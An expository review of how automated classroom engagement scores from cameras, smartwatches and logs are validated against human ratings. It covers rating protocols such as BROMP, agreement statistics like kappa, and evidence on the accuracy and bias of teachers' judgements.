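# Validating automated measures of student engagement against teacher judgements: agreement statistics and their limits

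## Engagement scores and what it means to check them against a teacher

Student engagement is involvement in learning. Teachers judge it constantly, usually without writing anything down, and they slow the explanation or change the task when a student looks puzzled or a table goes silent. Over the past two decades or so, researchers and companies have built systems that aim to automate part of this judgement. These systems use software to turn data from cameras, microphones, smartwatches or learning platform logs into a score for each student or for the whole class.

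*Investigating the Impact of a Real-time, Multimodal Student Engagement Analytics Technology* (2019) describes a system meant to let a teacher step in quickly when a student is about to disengage, whereas Sümer, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Engagement Analysis from Facial Videos in the Classroom*, mainly wanted to make it easier to analyse lesson videos for research and teacher training. Both uses require evidence that the score can be trusted, which usually comes from comparing it with a human rating of the same students. Developers report the match as a percentage or as Cohen's kappa, a coefficient that discounts the agreement expected by chance. A figure such as "85% agreement with teachers" (an invented example) means little unless the reader knows what the system and the human were rating, and who the human was.

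### Engagement, attention and where a student is looking

Most current work follows *School Engagement* (Fredricks, Blumenfeld and Paris, 2004) in treating engagement as having three components. Behavioural engagement is what the student does, such as taking part, persisting or asking questions. Emotional engagement is what the student feels, such as interest, boredom or liking for the teacher. Cognitive engagement is mental effort, from staying focused to choosing a good strategy for learning the material.

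A pupil can be high on one component and low on another. D'Mello (2021), in *Improving student engagement in and with digital learning technologies*, illustrates this with four invented pupils in a maths course. Keisha attends every lesson, listens, asks good questions and does her homework, yet maths is her least favourite subject. Marcus loves maths and plays maths games in his spare time, but the lessons are too easy for him, so he gets bored and looks for mistakes in what the teacher says. Rafael never speaks but takes detailed notes. A system that counted spoken contributions would rank Rafael last, and one that detected signs of boredom would give Marcus a lower score even while he was thinking hard. *SetEasy* (2026), which describes a classroom system that also recommends seating, defines all three components and then averages them into one overall figure. A single figure is convenient,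 but Keisha and Marcus could get the same one for different reasons.

In *Engagement Detection and Its Applications in Learning*, Booth, Bosch and D'Mello (2023) treat engagement as dependent on the component, the context and the timescale, which ranges from a few seconds of concentration to years of commitment to a subject. Classroom systems mostly work at the short end of that range. Their basic unit is the student-interval, meaning one student over a short period, perhaps ten seconds.

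Attention is narrower than engagement and means whether the student's mind is on the task at a given moment. It is easy to confuse with two things that a camera can record more directly: where the student is looking, and whether the student's behaviour fits the task. Suppose a biology teacher is explaining a diagram of the heart on the board while a student, Lena, takes notes. She is looking at her notebook, her behaviour is on-task, and she may be thinking about the valves of the heart. A minute later she puts down her pen and looks at the diagram while thinking about the weekend. She still looks on-task, but she is no longer paying attention. Software that gave higher scores for a raised head would score her higher at the second moment.

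Sümer and colleagues make the same point about students who listen while looking around or taking notes. China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026) reports that critics of Nanjing University's "head-up rate", the percentage of students with their heads raised, made the same objection, among others, in November 2026. Developers often have practical reasons for relying on such stand-ins. *A Novel Student Engagement Analysis of Real Classroom Teaching* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) infers attention from the direction of the whole body because students in a crowded room hide one another's faces. That inference may well be reasonable during a lecture, but even a very precise measurement of body angle doesn't show what the student is thinking about.

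Before comparing a score with a teacher's judgement, we need to know what the score measures. Liu, Jiang and Jiang (2025), in *Classroom Behavior Recognition Using Computer Vision*, sorted 80 studies by what their systems are designed to recognise and found four targets: physical actions, engagement, attention and emotion. If a system labels actions and a teacher rates engagement, poor agreement may only mean that they measured different things.

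### From sensors to the teacher's display

*Fairness-Aware Multimodal Transformer Modeling for Real-Time Student Attention Estimation* (Fragkiadakis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) describes a multimodal system for estimating student attention, meaning one that combines more than one kind of signal. Its data come from DIPSER, a collection of recordings from a classroom at the University of Alicante. The system is a useful example to follow, with Lena as the student.

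Scoring engagement automatically starts with sensors. For *DIPSER* (2025), Marquez-Carpintero, Suescun-Ferrandiz and colleagues put a camera on each student's desk, taking about ten images a second, and gave each student a smartwatch that recorded heart rate and movement. They also checked that the camera and watch clocks differed by less than half a second. Without such a check, software could match a student's face at one moment with watch data from another. Other classrooms use other sources, including audio, eye tracking and platform logs (*A review on data fusion in multimodal learning analytics*, 2025).

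Raw signals are too bulky to use directly, so the software computes features, numbers that summarise them. From an image of Lena's face it can estimate head pose (the angles at which her head is turned and tilted), the direction of her gaze, and expressions such as a smile or a frown. A wider shot shows posture and raised hands. Speech reveals who is talking and in what tone, and logs provide features such as the number of clicks or the length of the longest pause. Fragkiadakis and colleagues keep one image per second and pass it through an existing image-recognition network, which outputs a long list of numbers that have no everyday names. They average the watch readings over the same second, so ten seconds of data on Lena become ten sets of features.

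Some seconds never receive a score. Fragkiadakis and colleagues discard images in which the student's face is out of view, and Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues mention that students sometimes left the frame when they leaned over to speak to a neighbour. A teacher would have an opinion about that behaviour. If Lena does it, the teacher can still rate her, but the system may have no score to compare with that rating, so the validation would leave out the moments that reveal most about her engagement.

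The next step is fusion, which means combining the channels. One classifier can take the features from all channels, or each channel can produce its own score and the scores can then be combined. Sümer and colleagues tried both methods with head pose and facial expression. Fusion is attractive because one channel may supply information that another lacks. For example, a lowered head is ambiguous, but less so when the wrist is moving as if writing.

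The classifier is the part of the program that turns features into a category, such as "disengaged", or a number. For Lena, it estimates her attention in the last of the ten seconds on a scale from one to five. The window then slides forward by one second and the calculation starts again. Newer designs work from descriptions in words instead. *Context Matters* (Abdelkawy, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which handles images and text together, to name what a student is doing in each short segment of video. A language model then uses the sequence of actions, along with what the classmates are doing, to classify the student as engaged or disengaged.

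Finally, the system has to show its results to the teacher. Chen and colleagues draw a box around each student and an arrow for the direction of the body. Sümer and colleagues describe an earlier display that used colour to show teachers whose head was up and whose was down, and they complain that such a cue gives a teacher very little information. A display that colours engagement scores has a different weakness, because somebody must choose the score at which green turns to red. The teacher acts on the colour, so a study that validates only the underlying scores does not check that choice.

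An engagement score can be computed without any information about the purpose of the lesson. *MAVE* (2026) criticises existing classroom systems in general for producing isolated signals of engagement without connecting them to what the instructor was trying to achieve. The teacher knows that purpose, which is one reason to include the teacher's judgement in the comparison.

### Why human ratings appear twice

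A classifier's definition of engagement comes from people. In the usual procedure, as D'Mello describes it, developers record signals from students, obtain human ratings for the same periods, and train a model to relate the signals to the ratings. They then compare the model's output with human ratings on new data, for example from different students.

Human ratings are used in both training and testing. In training, the model adjusts itself until its output comes close to the ratings. It learns the raters' idea of engagement as far as its features allow, including any habit of marking down students who slouch. In testing, the model produces its scores without the ratings, and the scores are then compared with them. A human rating used for testing is called the reference rating. Engineers often call it "ground truth", which overstates its certainty, since it is a human opinion of a student.

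Training and testing a model require separate data. As Booth and colleagues point out, a flexible model can memorize the ratings attached to its training examples. Testing it on those examples therefore doesn't show how well it would rate new ones.

Some systems now work without being trained on engagement ratings. *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (2026) examines four general-purpose models that received only written instructions, though testing them still requires reference ratings. When a system uses ratings for both training and testing, different people may supply them. A vendor might train a product on labels from paid staff, and a school might then test it against its own teachers' ratings. If the two match poorly, the product may be bad, or the vendor's staff and the school's teachers may mean different things by "engaged". The agreement figure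 alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

People use these three words loosely, and a good deal of confusion about engagement scores starts there.

Agreement is the extent to which two sources give the same label to the same student in the same interval. If Lena's teacher and the system both mark her as engaged until the last five minutes of the lesson and disengaged after that, they agree.

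Reliability is how far repeated or independent measurements give the same result. Booth and colleagues, following the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, define it as "consistency of scores across replications of a testing procedure". If someone labels a recording of Lena today and gives it the same labels next month without looking at the first set, the labelling is reliable. Reliability overlaps with agreement, because agreement between two people who rate Lena independently under the same rules is also evidence of reliability. A teacher and a camera system don't follow the same rules, however, so a match between them is not the same kind of evidence.

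Validity is how far the evidence supports a stated interpretation and use of a score. Suppose the school takes Lena's low score to mean that she did not follow the lesson, and rings her parents. If the teacher and the system both rate students with lowered heads as disengaged, they will agree, and each may be consistent from day to day. But the school's interpretation is still wrong if Lena had her head down to take notes. Booth and colleagues count agreement with human ratings as one kind of evidence for validity, and add that the *Standards* call for several kinds.

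A score can be valid only for a particular interpretation and use. The evidence might be enough to justify a prompt that sends the teacher to Lena's table, where a glance will correct any mistake, but fall far short of justifying the phone call.

### Teachers, trained observers and annotators

The human in the comparison can be any of three people, and published work does not always keep them apart.

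The class's own teacher knows the students and set the task. In *大学课堂“抬头率”能说明什么？*, a commentary on the head-up rate, Liu Hong (2026) writes as a teacher that teachers interpret behaviour in light of the material, the task and the particular student, and that a percentage separated from the lesson hides those differences. Lena's teacher may know that she stops writing when she is lost. But the teacher is also busy teaching and cannot watch thirty people at once.

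A trained observer is someone, other than the teacher, who has been trained to rate students using a written protocol. Booth and colleagues describe BROMP, a widely used protocol in which the observer watches one student at a time for up to 20 seconds and records the student's emotional state and whether they are on task. The observer sets the order of students beforehand so that a commotion doesn't affect who gets watched.

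An annotator labels recorded clips or images afterwards. For DIPSER, experts went through the recordings at one image per second and marked each change in a student's attention on a scale from one to five. *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis* (2025) reports an exercise in which ten annotators sorted clips into four levels of engagement, with written guidelines and at most two viewings of each clip. Annotators have time to reflect, unlike anyone in a live lesson. But as Booth and colleagues note, they cannot account for anything the video did not capture.

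Whether a person rates as a teacher or as an annotator depends on their relationship to the students. D'Mello mentions that teachers have sometimes coded engagement from video. A teacher who labels clips of somebody else's class is working as an annotator, with a teacher's experience but without knowledge of those students.

Comparing a system with annotators therefore does not show whether it agrees with teachers. Fragkiadakis and colleagues use the average of the available expert labels as their reference, which is sensible for their purpose. A close match with it would show that the system approximates what experts conclude from recordings. Lena's teacher has not rated anything, so separate data would be needed to find out whether that teacher agrees with the experts. The same caution applies to *SetEasy*, whose reference is a questionnaire that students fill in about themselves.

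To validate an engagement score against teachers' judgements, investigators first state what the score means and how the school will use it. They then choose the raters and the length of the interval, and collect ratings from people who cannot see the system's output. They check how consistent those ratings are before using them as the standard. Next they run the system on students whose data was not used to train it, match its labels to the ratings interval by interval, and calculate agreement and its uncertainty using statistics that suit the categories. They also look for other kinds of evidence before deciding which uses of the score the results support.

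## Collecting the human ratings

A validation can be no better than its reference ratings, and researchers collect these ratings in very different ways. In *Inconsistencies in the Definition and Annotation of Student Engagement in Virtual Learning Datasets*, Khan, Abedi and Colella (2022) compared 30 datasets built for engagement systems in online learning on seven dimensions. These dimensions also serve as a list of choices for anyone planning to collect ratings.

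| Dimension | The choice | Range across the 30 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Who rates | Experts, untrained students, online crowdworkers, the students themselves |
| Data modality | What the rater sees and hears | Still images, video, audio, screen recordings, mouse movements |
| Timing | During the session or afterwards | Nearly always afterwards; one dataset with live observers |
| Temporal resolution | How long a stretch gets one label | A single video frame, one second to 30 minutes, a whole session |
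| Level of abstraction | One overall judgement or separate components | Mostly one overall judgement, or only one component |
| Combination | How component ratings become one value | Fixed rules in some, no combining in others |
| Quantification | Categories or numbers | Two to six levels, unordered categories, continuous scores |

Very few of the 30 studies used a scale that already had published evidence of reliability and validity. The review leaves out face-to-face classrooms, and its types of rater do not include the class's own teacher.

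### Who rates, and what they can see and hear

The choice of raters should depend on the intended claim. Only teachers' own ratings can support a claim about agreement with teachers. Trained observers or annotators are better for a claim that the system recognises a defined behaviour, because they apply one written definition to every student. Crowdworkers are cheap and fast, but without training they fall back on their own idea of engagement. Khan and colleagues mention critics of DAiSEE, a public dataset with crowdsourced labels, who supported their criticism with clips of one student supposedly showing different levels of engagement. Sümer and colleagues rule out crowdsourcing for student engagement altogether, on ethical grounds and because raters need special training.

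Students can also rate themselves. In *Says Who?*, Zambrano, Nasiar and colleagues collected self-reports and live observations for 124 middle-school students playing a science game, then trained separate emotion detectors on each. The two sets of detectors relied on different features of the students' play. Those trained on self-reports seemed to reflect underlying motivation, while those trained on observations seemed closer to the experience of the moment. Both sources can be right, because a student can feel bored and still work with visible concentration, but a developer who swaps one for the other changes what the detector measures.

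Observers can rate students live or from video. A live observer can take in the whole room, including the student's screen and any quarrel nearby. Observers using the live BROMP protocol skip a student who is clearly upset about something social, and Zambrano and colleagues doubt that an annotator could always recognise such a case on video. But live observers cannot replay anything, and their presence may change how students behave. Their coverage is also limited, because an observer who spends 3 to 20 seconds on each student needs between a minute and a half and ten minutes to get round a class of thirty.

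Video allows annotators to label every second in which a student is visible, and several people can label the same material. HELP's developers cited BROMP's limited coverage and observer effect among their reasons for designing a video-based protocol instead. Khan and colleagues object that the developers did not show that removing the observer from the room produced better labels. Having only a handful of ratings per student, or notes about students staring at the observer, suggests that live rating was the wrong choice. Gaps in the labels whenever certain students lean out of the frame suggest a problem with using video.

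Raters may or may not hear the sound and know what the lesson involves. In *The Faces of Engagement* (2014), which later datasets imitated, Whitehill, Serpell and colleagues left out the sound. They filmed 34 undergraduates playing reasoning and memory games on an iPad in a private room. Student labellers then watched silent clips or looked at still images and rated how engaged each person appeared, from 1 (not engaged at all) to 4 (very engaged). The labellers knew what the task was but were told not to guess at anyone's mental state. They gave a 1 for a blink in a still image and for any look away from the iPad. When one player turned to listen to the experimenter, the labeller rated him as disengaged in the still images but highly engaged in the clip, where he was obviously listening.

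Silent video gives annotators roughly the same information that the camera gives the software, so their ratings are a fair test of the software. They are a poor substitute for a teacher's ratings, because the teacher would have heard the question the student was answering. If the annotators and the teacher disagree mainly during discussion, group work and note-taking, the annotators probably lacked context.

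### Intervals, scales and the number of raters

Whitehill and colleagues also tried different lengths of interval. Agreement, measured with a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.39 for 60-second clips, 0.68 for ten-second clips and 0.56 for single images. Labellers found the 60-second clips awkward to rate because a student could start listless and finish absorbed. However, some of the gap between the long and short clips may be due to the number of labellers, which was two for the long clips and seven for the short ones. The researchers compared each labeller with the average of the others, and an average of six people's ratings is steadier than one person's.

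Still, the labellers' complaint makes sense. Khan and colleagues cite research in which learners' emotional states changed roughly every ten seconds to a minute, so a five-minute label is likely to cover several states. A validation needs a rule for intervals in which the student's engagement changes, but none of the protocols in their review gave one. The rater might code the first state or the one that lasted longest, and the system's score has to refer to the same state. The system of Fragkiadakis and colleagues scores the last second of a ten-second interval, so a rater who coded the first state would be describing a different moment.

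Merging levels of the rating scale can raise agreement without any change in the raters' judgements. Suppose two raters label 100 student-intervals on four levels and agree on 60. Of the other 40, they split between levels 3 and 4 on 30, between levels 1 and 2 on six, and between levels 2 and 3 on four. Merging levels 1 and 2 into "disengaged" and levels 3 and 4 into "engaged" leaves only the last four disagreements, so agreement rises from 60% to 96%. Merging levels can never lower percentage agreement. It often raises kappa as well, but not always, because chance agreement rises too.

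Whitehill and colleagues obtained their best-known figure, a kappa of 0.96, by leaving out the middle levels of engagement and measuring only how well labellers agreed when telling level 1 from level 4. For all four levels of still images, kappa was 0.56. In the larger of their two groups of students, levels 2 and 3 made up 56% of the images selected for analysis. Labellers found it hard to distinguish neighbouring levels. Where the averaged label was 4, individual labellers chose 3 more often than 4, by 55% to 42%.

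Coarse categories are reasonable if the school needs only a coarse answer. Two levels are enough for a display that flags students who have closed their eyes. A system sold as showing a gradual loss of interest needs more levels, because a buyer could not tell from a kappa of 0.96 for the extremes whether it detects the stages between them. If a scale is too coarse to separate the students in a particular class, nearly every rating will fall into one category.

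In the same study, the researchers looked for a link with test results. Students took a three-minute test on one of the games before and after 35 minutes of practice. Among the 21 students in this analysis, the share of images at level 4 correlated 0.47 with the second test score, about as well as the first test score did (0.44). With the first score held constant, the correlation fell to 0.29, too weak to distinguish from zero in so small a group. The researchers also found no significant link with improvement between the tests. Students who were already good at the game may have looked more engaged while playing it. The researchers suspected that high scorers had less room to improve.

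At least two people need to rate the same sample, because one person's ratings can't be used to check consistency between raters. With only two raters, however, a disagreement doesn't show which one differs from most raters. Averages also become more stable as raters are added, so reports should state whether a reliability figure describes one rater or the average of several.

### BROMP

The protocol is named after its developers, Ocumpaugh, Baker and Rodrigo, whose *Baker Rodrigo Ocumpaugh Monitoring Protocol (BROMP) 2.0 Technical and Training Manual* describes both the coding and the training. The University of Pennsylvania lists seven countries where observers can now be certified.

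Before the lesson, the observer agrees with the teacher on a dull explanation for the visit, loads the coding scheme on a phone and fixes the order of students. Watching the class come in helps, because some students' resting faces look sad or confused. The observer then glances at the first student on the list and enters a code for behaviour and a code for emotional state. The behaviour code is usually on task, on-task conversation, off task or "gaming the system", which means exploiting the software to move ahead without learning. The emotional state is usually coded as boredom, confusion, frustration or engaged concentration.

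The observer records only the first state they see, even if the student changes while they are watching, and uses the rest of the 20 seconds to interpret it. A yawn, for instance, may mean boredom or too little sleep, and what the student does next often shows which. If it doesn't, the observer enters a question mark and moves on to the next student, returning to the top of the list after the last.

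Because the usual scheme codes behaviour and emotion separately, a student absorbed in doodling can be coded as both off task and in engaged concentration. A developer who used only the emotion code as the reference would train the software to classify this student as engaged.

Training has three phases. Novices first read the manual and discuss ambiguous cases with a certified coder. They then shadow a trainer in a real classroom, often for two or three lessons, while the trainer quietly explains each decision. Finally, the two code the same students separately, using a hand signal or countdown to start at the same instant. Ocumpaugh and colleagues recommend at least 60 such observations, and ideally ten of each category, before calculating kappa. The novice must reach a kappa of 0.6 for behaviour and for emotion separately. Many need several attempts, and they get further practice on the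 cases where they differed from the trainer.

Ocumpaugh and colleagues call this threshold, like all such cut-offs, arbitrary, because the same kappa is harder to reach in some datasets than in others. Before calculating kappa for a code, they discard any observation to which either person gave a question mark for that code. This is sensible for training, but the resulting kappa describes only moments that both people found codable. Certification shows that an observer codes much as the trainer does, so if the trainer tends to read shyness as boredom, a certified observer is likely to do so too.

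### The joystick scale

Sümer and colleagues used a very different protocol, which researchers had first tried in university seminars. An annotator watches one student on video and moves a joystick as the student's behaviour changes, while software records a value every second. The scale runs from −2 to +2. The lowest values represent off-task behaviour that disturbs others, such as walking around to interrupt them. Values near zero represent quiet, passive behaviour, and the highest represent asking questions or explaining the material to a classmate. The scale combines the familiar on-task/off-task distinction with the ICAP framework, which sorts learning activities into interactive, constructive, active and passive.

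In the seminars, annotators rated the students in random order, with instructions to judge only visible behaviour and ignore their earlier ratings. They could start rating the study's own material only after reaching an intraclass correlation of 0.60 with an expert.

Sümer and colleagues used the scale in a German secondary school. They picked 15 of the 128 recorded students, partly because these students were visible in several lessons, and took 15 to 20 minutes of teacher-led instruction from each recording. Two raters labelled all of it. The intraclass correlation for their average was 0.77, which the usual conversion puts at roughly 0.63 for a single rater. The researchers then used the average of the two ratings for each second as the reference.

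A continuous scale preserves small changes that categories would hide and lets researchers choose the interval later, but it is demanding to use. Whitehill and colleagues had tried a similar method with arrow keys and abandoned it. Their labellers got used to each student's recent level and began to rate relative to it, so a 3 for one student no longer meant the same as a 3 for another. They were also unsure how to rate a brief glance away, and they struggled to keep their key presses in time with the video. Training may reduce these problems. If it has not, the ratings for very different students will drift towards the same middle value, or two raters' curves will have the same shape but one will lag by a second or two.

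Because clearly disengaged behaviour was rare, Sümer and colleagues labelled ratings up to 0.35 "low", those from there to 0.65 "medium" and the rest "high". The medium band is 0.3 wide on a scale with a range of 4. The "low" category includes both students who disrupt the lesson and students who listen passively, so a teacher who considers only the disruptive students disengaged can disagree with the label without having misjudged anyone.

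### Higher reliability without better ratings

Researchers like to report high reliability, but some ways of raising it, such as replacing judgement with a checklist, don't make the ratings more valid.

In *CMOSE* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), seven labellers rated 12,193 short clips of people in online presentation classes, using an expert-written list of behaviours that indicate engagement or disengagement. The intraclass correlation was 0.84, which is high, especially for a single rater. But the experts behind the list did not always agree. Two of them scored the behaviours, with higher scores meaning more engaged. One gave speaking a 6 and crossed arms a 4, while the other gave them a 10 and a 7. Both gave looking down a 4, near the bottom of their range.

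Labellers who follow such a list will all mark Lena down when she looks at her notebook to take notes. Their excellent agreement will show only that the rule is easy to apply. A camera system that measures head angle would agree closely with these labels for the same reason.

Written definitions are still useful, since raters without them may be rating different things, but it is risky to let one visible cue decide the rating. Ocumpaugh and colleagues tell observers to weigh posture, speech, face and context together, and report that in their experience concentrating on single cues lowered agreement. That seems to contradict the CMOSE result, but the tasks differ. BROMP observers have to infer confusion or boredom, which they can't do from a single cue, whereas a list that ties the score to the cue leaves little to infer. The BROMP developers also warn against drilling observers to rate ambiguous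 behaviour consistently, because this can push doubtful cases into one category.

Another way is to remove the raters who disagree. Kaur, Mustafa and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction and Localization of Student Engagement in the Wild*, had five annotators watch each video of about five minutes with the sound off and give it a single score from 0 to 3. They considered annotators with a kappa below 0.4 less reliable and ignored their labels. They averaged the remaining labels and rounded the result to get what they called the ground truth.

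Some annotators are careless and their labels add noise, but low agreement alone cannot identify them. For example, four annotators might give a low rating to every student whose head is lowered, while a fifth notices which students are writing. The fifth would have the lowest agreement. Removing that annotator would raise reliability, but it would also remove the only person who was rating engagement.

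A fairer rule for excluding a rater relies on evidence other than disagreement, such as the rater skipping through the videos or reversing the rating scale. The investigators should write the rule before they see any results and report the figures with and without the excluded rater.

Dropping difficult material has a similar effect. Whitehill and colleagues discarded 3,788 of 13,584 images because two labels differed by more than one level. On one part of the data, their classifier's average AUC was 0.763 without the disputed images and 0.757 with them. This is reassuring about the classifier, but the discarded moments are still unclear to human raters, and a system used in a classroom would have to score them too.

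Discussion between raters needs the same care. Two raters who talk through a disagreement can produce a better label, but once they settle on a joint answer, their agreement is no longer evidence that either would have reached it alone.

### When the rater is the class's own teacher

A teacher in the middle of a lesson cannot label thirty students every ten seconds. Asking for ratings after the lesson avoids the interruption but may produce general impressions rather than judgements about particular moments. A workable compromise, adapted from BROMP, is for the teacher to rate two named students at six unpredictable times in a lesson, prompted silently by a device such as a vibrating watch. That gives 12 ratings per lesson and 240 over twenty lessons, each tied to a known time. The teacher can also rate recordings of the class later, with more time to think and the same knowledge of the students,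 but these ratings are no longer judgements made while teaching.

Teachers' knowledge of their students makes their ratings valuable but can also bias them. A teacher may assume that a student who gets good marks is listening, or give a student with a history of trouble a low rating for an innocent glance out of the window. How accurate teachers are under these conditions has to be tested, but if a student's rating hardly changes from one moment to the next while the behaviour on video does, the teacher may be rating the student's reputation. The wording of the rating form matters too. Whitehill and colleagues complained that items such as "sitting quietly" measure compliance more than engagement.

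Most classes have only one teacher, so there is no second rater who knows the students as well. A co-teacher or regular classroom assistant comes closest. If there is neither, the teacher can rate the same sample of recorded moments twice, some weeks apart. This tests the teacher's consistency, but not whether another teacher who knew the class would agree.

Teachers, unlike most annotators hired from outside, may have seen the system's output before they give a rating. If the display marks a student as disengaged, the teacher may look for signs of boredom and find them, and the resulting agreement would partly reflect the display's influence on the rating. The display can also create false disagreement. If it prompts the teacher to ask the student a question, the student may be engaged again by the time the teacher records the rating.

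### Keeping the ratings independent

The following procedure suits a school or research team that has a teacher, at least one other rater and access to the system's stored scores.

1. Write down the definition of engagement, the scale, the interval, the rule for changes within an interval and the grounds for excluding a rating. Do this before anyone collects data.
2. Run the system with its display off. Store the scores where neither the teacher nor the other raters can open them.
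3. Choose students and times at random. If disengagement is so rare that the sample needs extra moments flagged by the system, mix them with the random ones, do not tell the raters which are which, and keep a record so that the analysis can allow for it.
4. Have the teacher enter each rating at the prompt, with an automatic time stamp and no option to edit it later.
5. Keep the raters apart. Observers and annotators should not see students' marks, the teacher's ratings or one another's. Show annotators the clips in random order, with different students mixed together.
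6. Let raters answer "cannot tell", and count those answers.
7. Calculate reliability from the first, separate ratings. If the raters later discuss their differences, save the agreed labels in a new file and keep the originals.
8. Lock all the ratings before matching them to the system's scores, preferably with someone other than the vendor doing the matching.
9. Ask the raters afterwards whether they saw or heard about any scores, and report what they say.

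Hiding the display is less effective in a school that has used the system for months. Its teachers may have learned to notice whatever turns the display red, and they will keep doing so when the screen is off. Teachers who have never used the system, each rating their own class, are a better choice for the main comparison. The school can still collect ratings from experienced users, but should analyse them separately.

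## How accurately teachers and observers judge engagement

Independent, time-stamped ratings can still be wrong. No instrument measures engagement directly, so to find out how often the ratings are wrong, researchers usually compare them with students' own reports, and occasionally with recordings of brain activity. Both methods also have errors. For this reason, some researchers speak of "agreement" instead of "accuracy" when the judgement concerns an inner state, as Zurbriggen, Nusser and colleagues (2023) point out in *Teachers’ judgment accuracy of students’ subjective well-being in school*.

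A rater can be good at describing a student's engagement in general, over a term or more of lessons, but poor at judging it in a particular ten or twenty seconds, or the other way round. Suppose Lena is engaged in 90% of intervals and her classmate Omar in 60%. A teacher who knows this could write a fair school report on both. But if the teacher relies on that knowledge and enters "engaged" for Lena at every prompt, 90% of those ratings will be right and the teacher will miss every moment when she wasn't engaged. Conversely, single glances are unreliable, but the average of two hundred may put Lena and Omar in the right order, as long as the errors are random and don't consistently favour one student.

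An engagement system that scores student-intervals needs a reference that is accurate about moments. Much of the research on teachers is about terms.

### Teachers' judgements over a term

Academic achievement is a useful comparison because tests give researchers a fairly firm standard. Kaufmann (2024), in *Teachers’ judgment accuracy*, combined 122 studies that compared teachers' judgements of 85,878 students' academic abilities with another measure, typically a test score. The average correlation was 0.58, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Tests and judgements both contain random error, which lowers the correlation, and correcting for it raised the average to 0.65. Kaufmann estimated that about four in five comparable studies would have corrected correlations between 0.48 and 0.81.

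A correlation shows whether teachers put their students in roughly the right order, but not whether they get the level right. A teacher who predicts every mark ten points too high still has a correlation of 1. Urhahne and Wijnia (2021), in *A review on the accuracy of teacher judgments*, found that teachers tend to overestimate how well students do on standardised tests. If a cut-off is used to identify disengaged students, a teacher who rates everyone's engagement one level too high can rank the class perfectly and still identify too few of them.

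Evidence from six Korean high schools is encouraging for judgements of engagement itself. Eight teachers rated each of their students on three aspects of motivation and four of engagement, and the students answered questionnaires about the same seven aspects. The researchers then controlled for achievement. Otherwise, the two sets of ratings could match merely because teachers assume that students with good marks are keen and those students describe themselves as keen. After the adjustment, the teachers' engagement ratings still corresponded to the students' reports, but their motivation ratings did not.

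This result makes sense, because a teacher can see effort and participation but has to guess at the reasons behind them. It also supports using teachers as a reference for engagement, but only for general impressions of each student. However, eight teachers is a very small sample, and one coefficient for behavioural engagement was just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold (0.21, p = 0.052) until the researchers added students' gender and grade to the analysis (0.22, p < 0.05).

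Zurbriggen and colleagues had far more data, although they studied well-being rather than engagement. They compared the self-reports of 2,592 German sixth-graders with ratings by 432 homeroom teachers, who have the main responsibility for a class. Students and teachers rated similar short statements about how the student felt at school, how well the student fitted in with classmates, and how able the student felt academically. The correlations, corrected for measurement error, were 0.35 for emotional well-being, 0.42 for social inclusion and 0.57 for academic self-concept. Squaring these correlations shows that the students' reports could account for 12%, 18% and 33% of the variation in teachers' ratings.

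Emotional well-being, the closest of the three to emotional engagement, had the weakest match between teachers' and students' ratings. The teachers' answers were still extremely consistent across the statements on each scale, with reliability between 0.96 and 0.98, so careless answers do not explain the low correlations. Teachers had a settled view of each student, but it often differed from the student's own.

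To explain such results, Zurbriggen and colleagues use Funder's realistic accuracy model, which sets out four conditions for judging another person correctly. The person must do something relevant to the trait or state, and the judge must have access to that behaviour, notice it and interpret it correctly. Academic self-concept does well on the first two conditions, because marks influence it and teachers know the marks. Feelings are harder to judge because students may not show them and teachers may miss or misread the signs. If the heart diagram confuses Lena, she may keep a polite face. If she frowns, the teacher may be writing on the board and not see it, or may mistake the frown for boredom.

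A camera records continuously, so it could help teachers notice signs of confusion. It can't help when confusion produces no visible sign, and the software still has to interpret a visible sign such as a frown.

### Halo effects and bias

Zurbriggen and colleagues found signs of a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of someone spreads to ratings of separate qualities. The correlations between feeling happy, having friends and feeling able ranged from 0.48 to 0.70 in teachers' ratings and from 0.39 to 0.51 in students' own ratings, so teachers distinguished less between the three. Teachers' ratings of a student's emotional well-being also correlated about as strongly with the student's academic self-concept (0.37) as with the student's own report of emotional well-being (0.35).

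This effect could easily lead a teacher to misjudge Keisha, the invented pupil who works hard at maths but likes it least of all her subjects. The teacher might well assume that she enjoys the lessons. If a developer used that teacher's ratings to test a detector of emotional engagement, the detector would appear more accurate the more closely it followed the teacher's general idea of a good student.

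To look for bias, the same researchers tested which student characteristics predicted the part of the teachers' ratings that the students' self-reports did not explain. In the standardised coefficients below, a positive number means that teachers rated these students higher than the students' own reports would suggest, with the other characteristics held constant.

| Student characteristic | Emotional well-being | Social inclusion | Academic self-concept |
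|---|---|---|---|
| Girl | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Special educational needs | −0.08 | −0.16 | −0.29 |
| German as main language at home | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.10 |
| Higher reading score | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Higher maths score | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.42 |

Achievement had the largest effects. Teachers understandably expect good readers to feel capable, but they also rated them as happier and better liked than those students said they were. This suggests that teachers whose judgements are used to validate engagement scores may notice boredom more readily in struggling students than in high-achieving ones.

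The other results are harder to interpret, because a gap between two people's views doesn't show whose view is wrong. Teachers may be lenient towards girls. Zurbriggen and colleagues also suggest that girls may show positive feelings more openly and hide negative ones, which would tend to make any observer overrate their well-being. They interpret the lower ratings for students with special educational needs as a reverse halo effect, or possibly a stigma. On social inclusion, however, they say the teachers may have been closer to the classmates' opinion than the students were. In earlier research, classmates accepted students with special needs less than other students, but the students with special needs often had a more positive impression.

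There is less evidence on ethnicity. Several studies that Zurbriggen and colleagues cite found that teachers systematically underestimated students from marginalised groups, including ethnic minorities. Their own study recorded home language rather than ethnicity, and home language made a difference only for academic self-concept. Bias in ratings of engagement may also differ in size, or even direction, from bias in ratings of ability or well-being.

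Kaufmann found no clear difference in teachers' accuracy between studies with a low, balanced or high proportion of girls. This can't rule out the kind of bias in the table. The analysis compared 31 whole studies, so it could not show how a teacher rates a girl and a boy in the same room. It also used correlations, and the correlation among the girls would not change if a teacher added half a level to every girl's rating.

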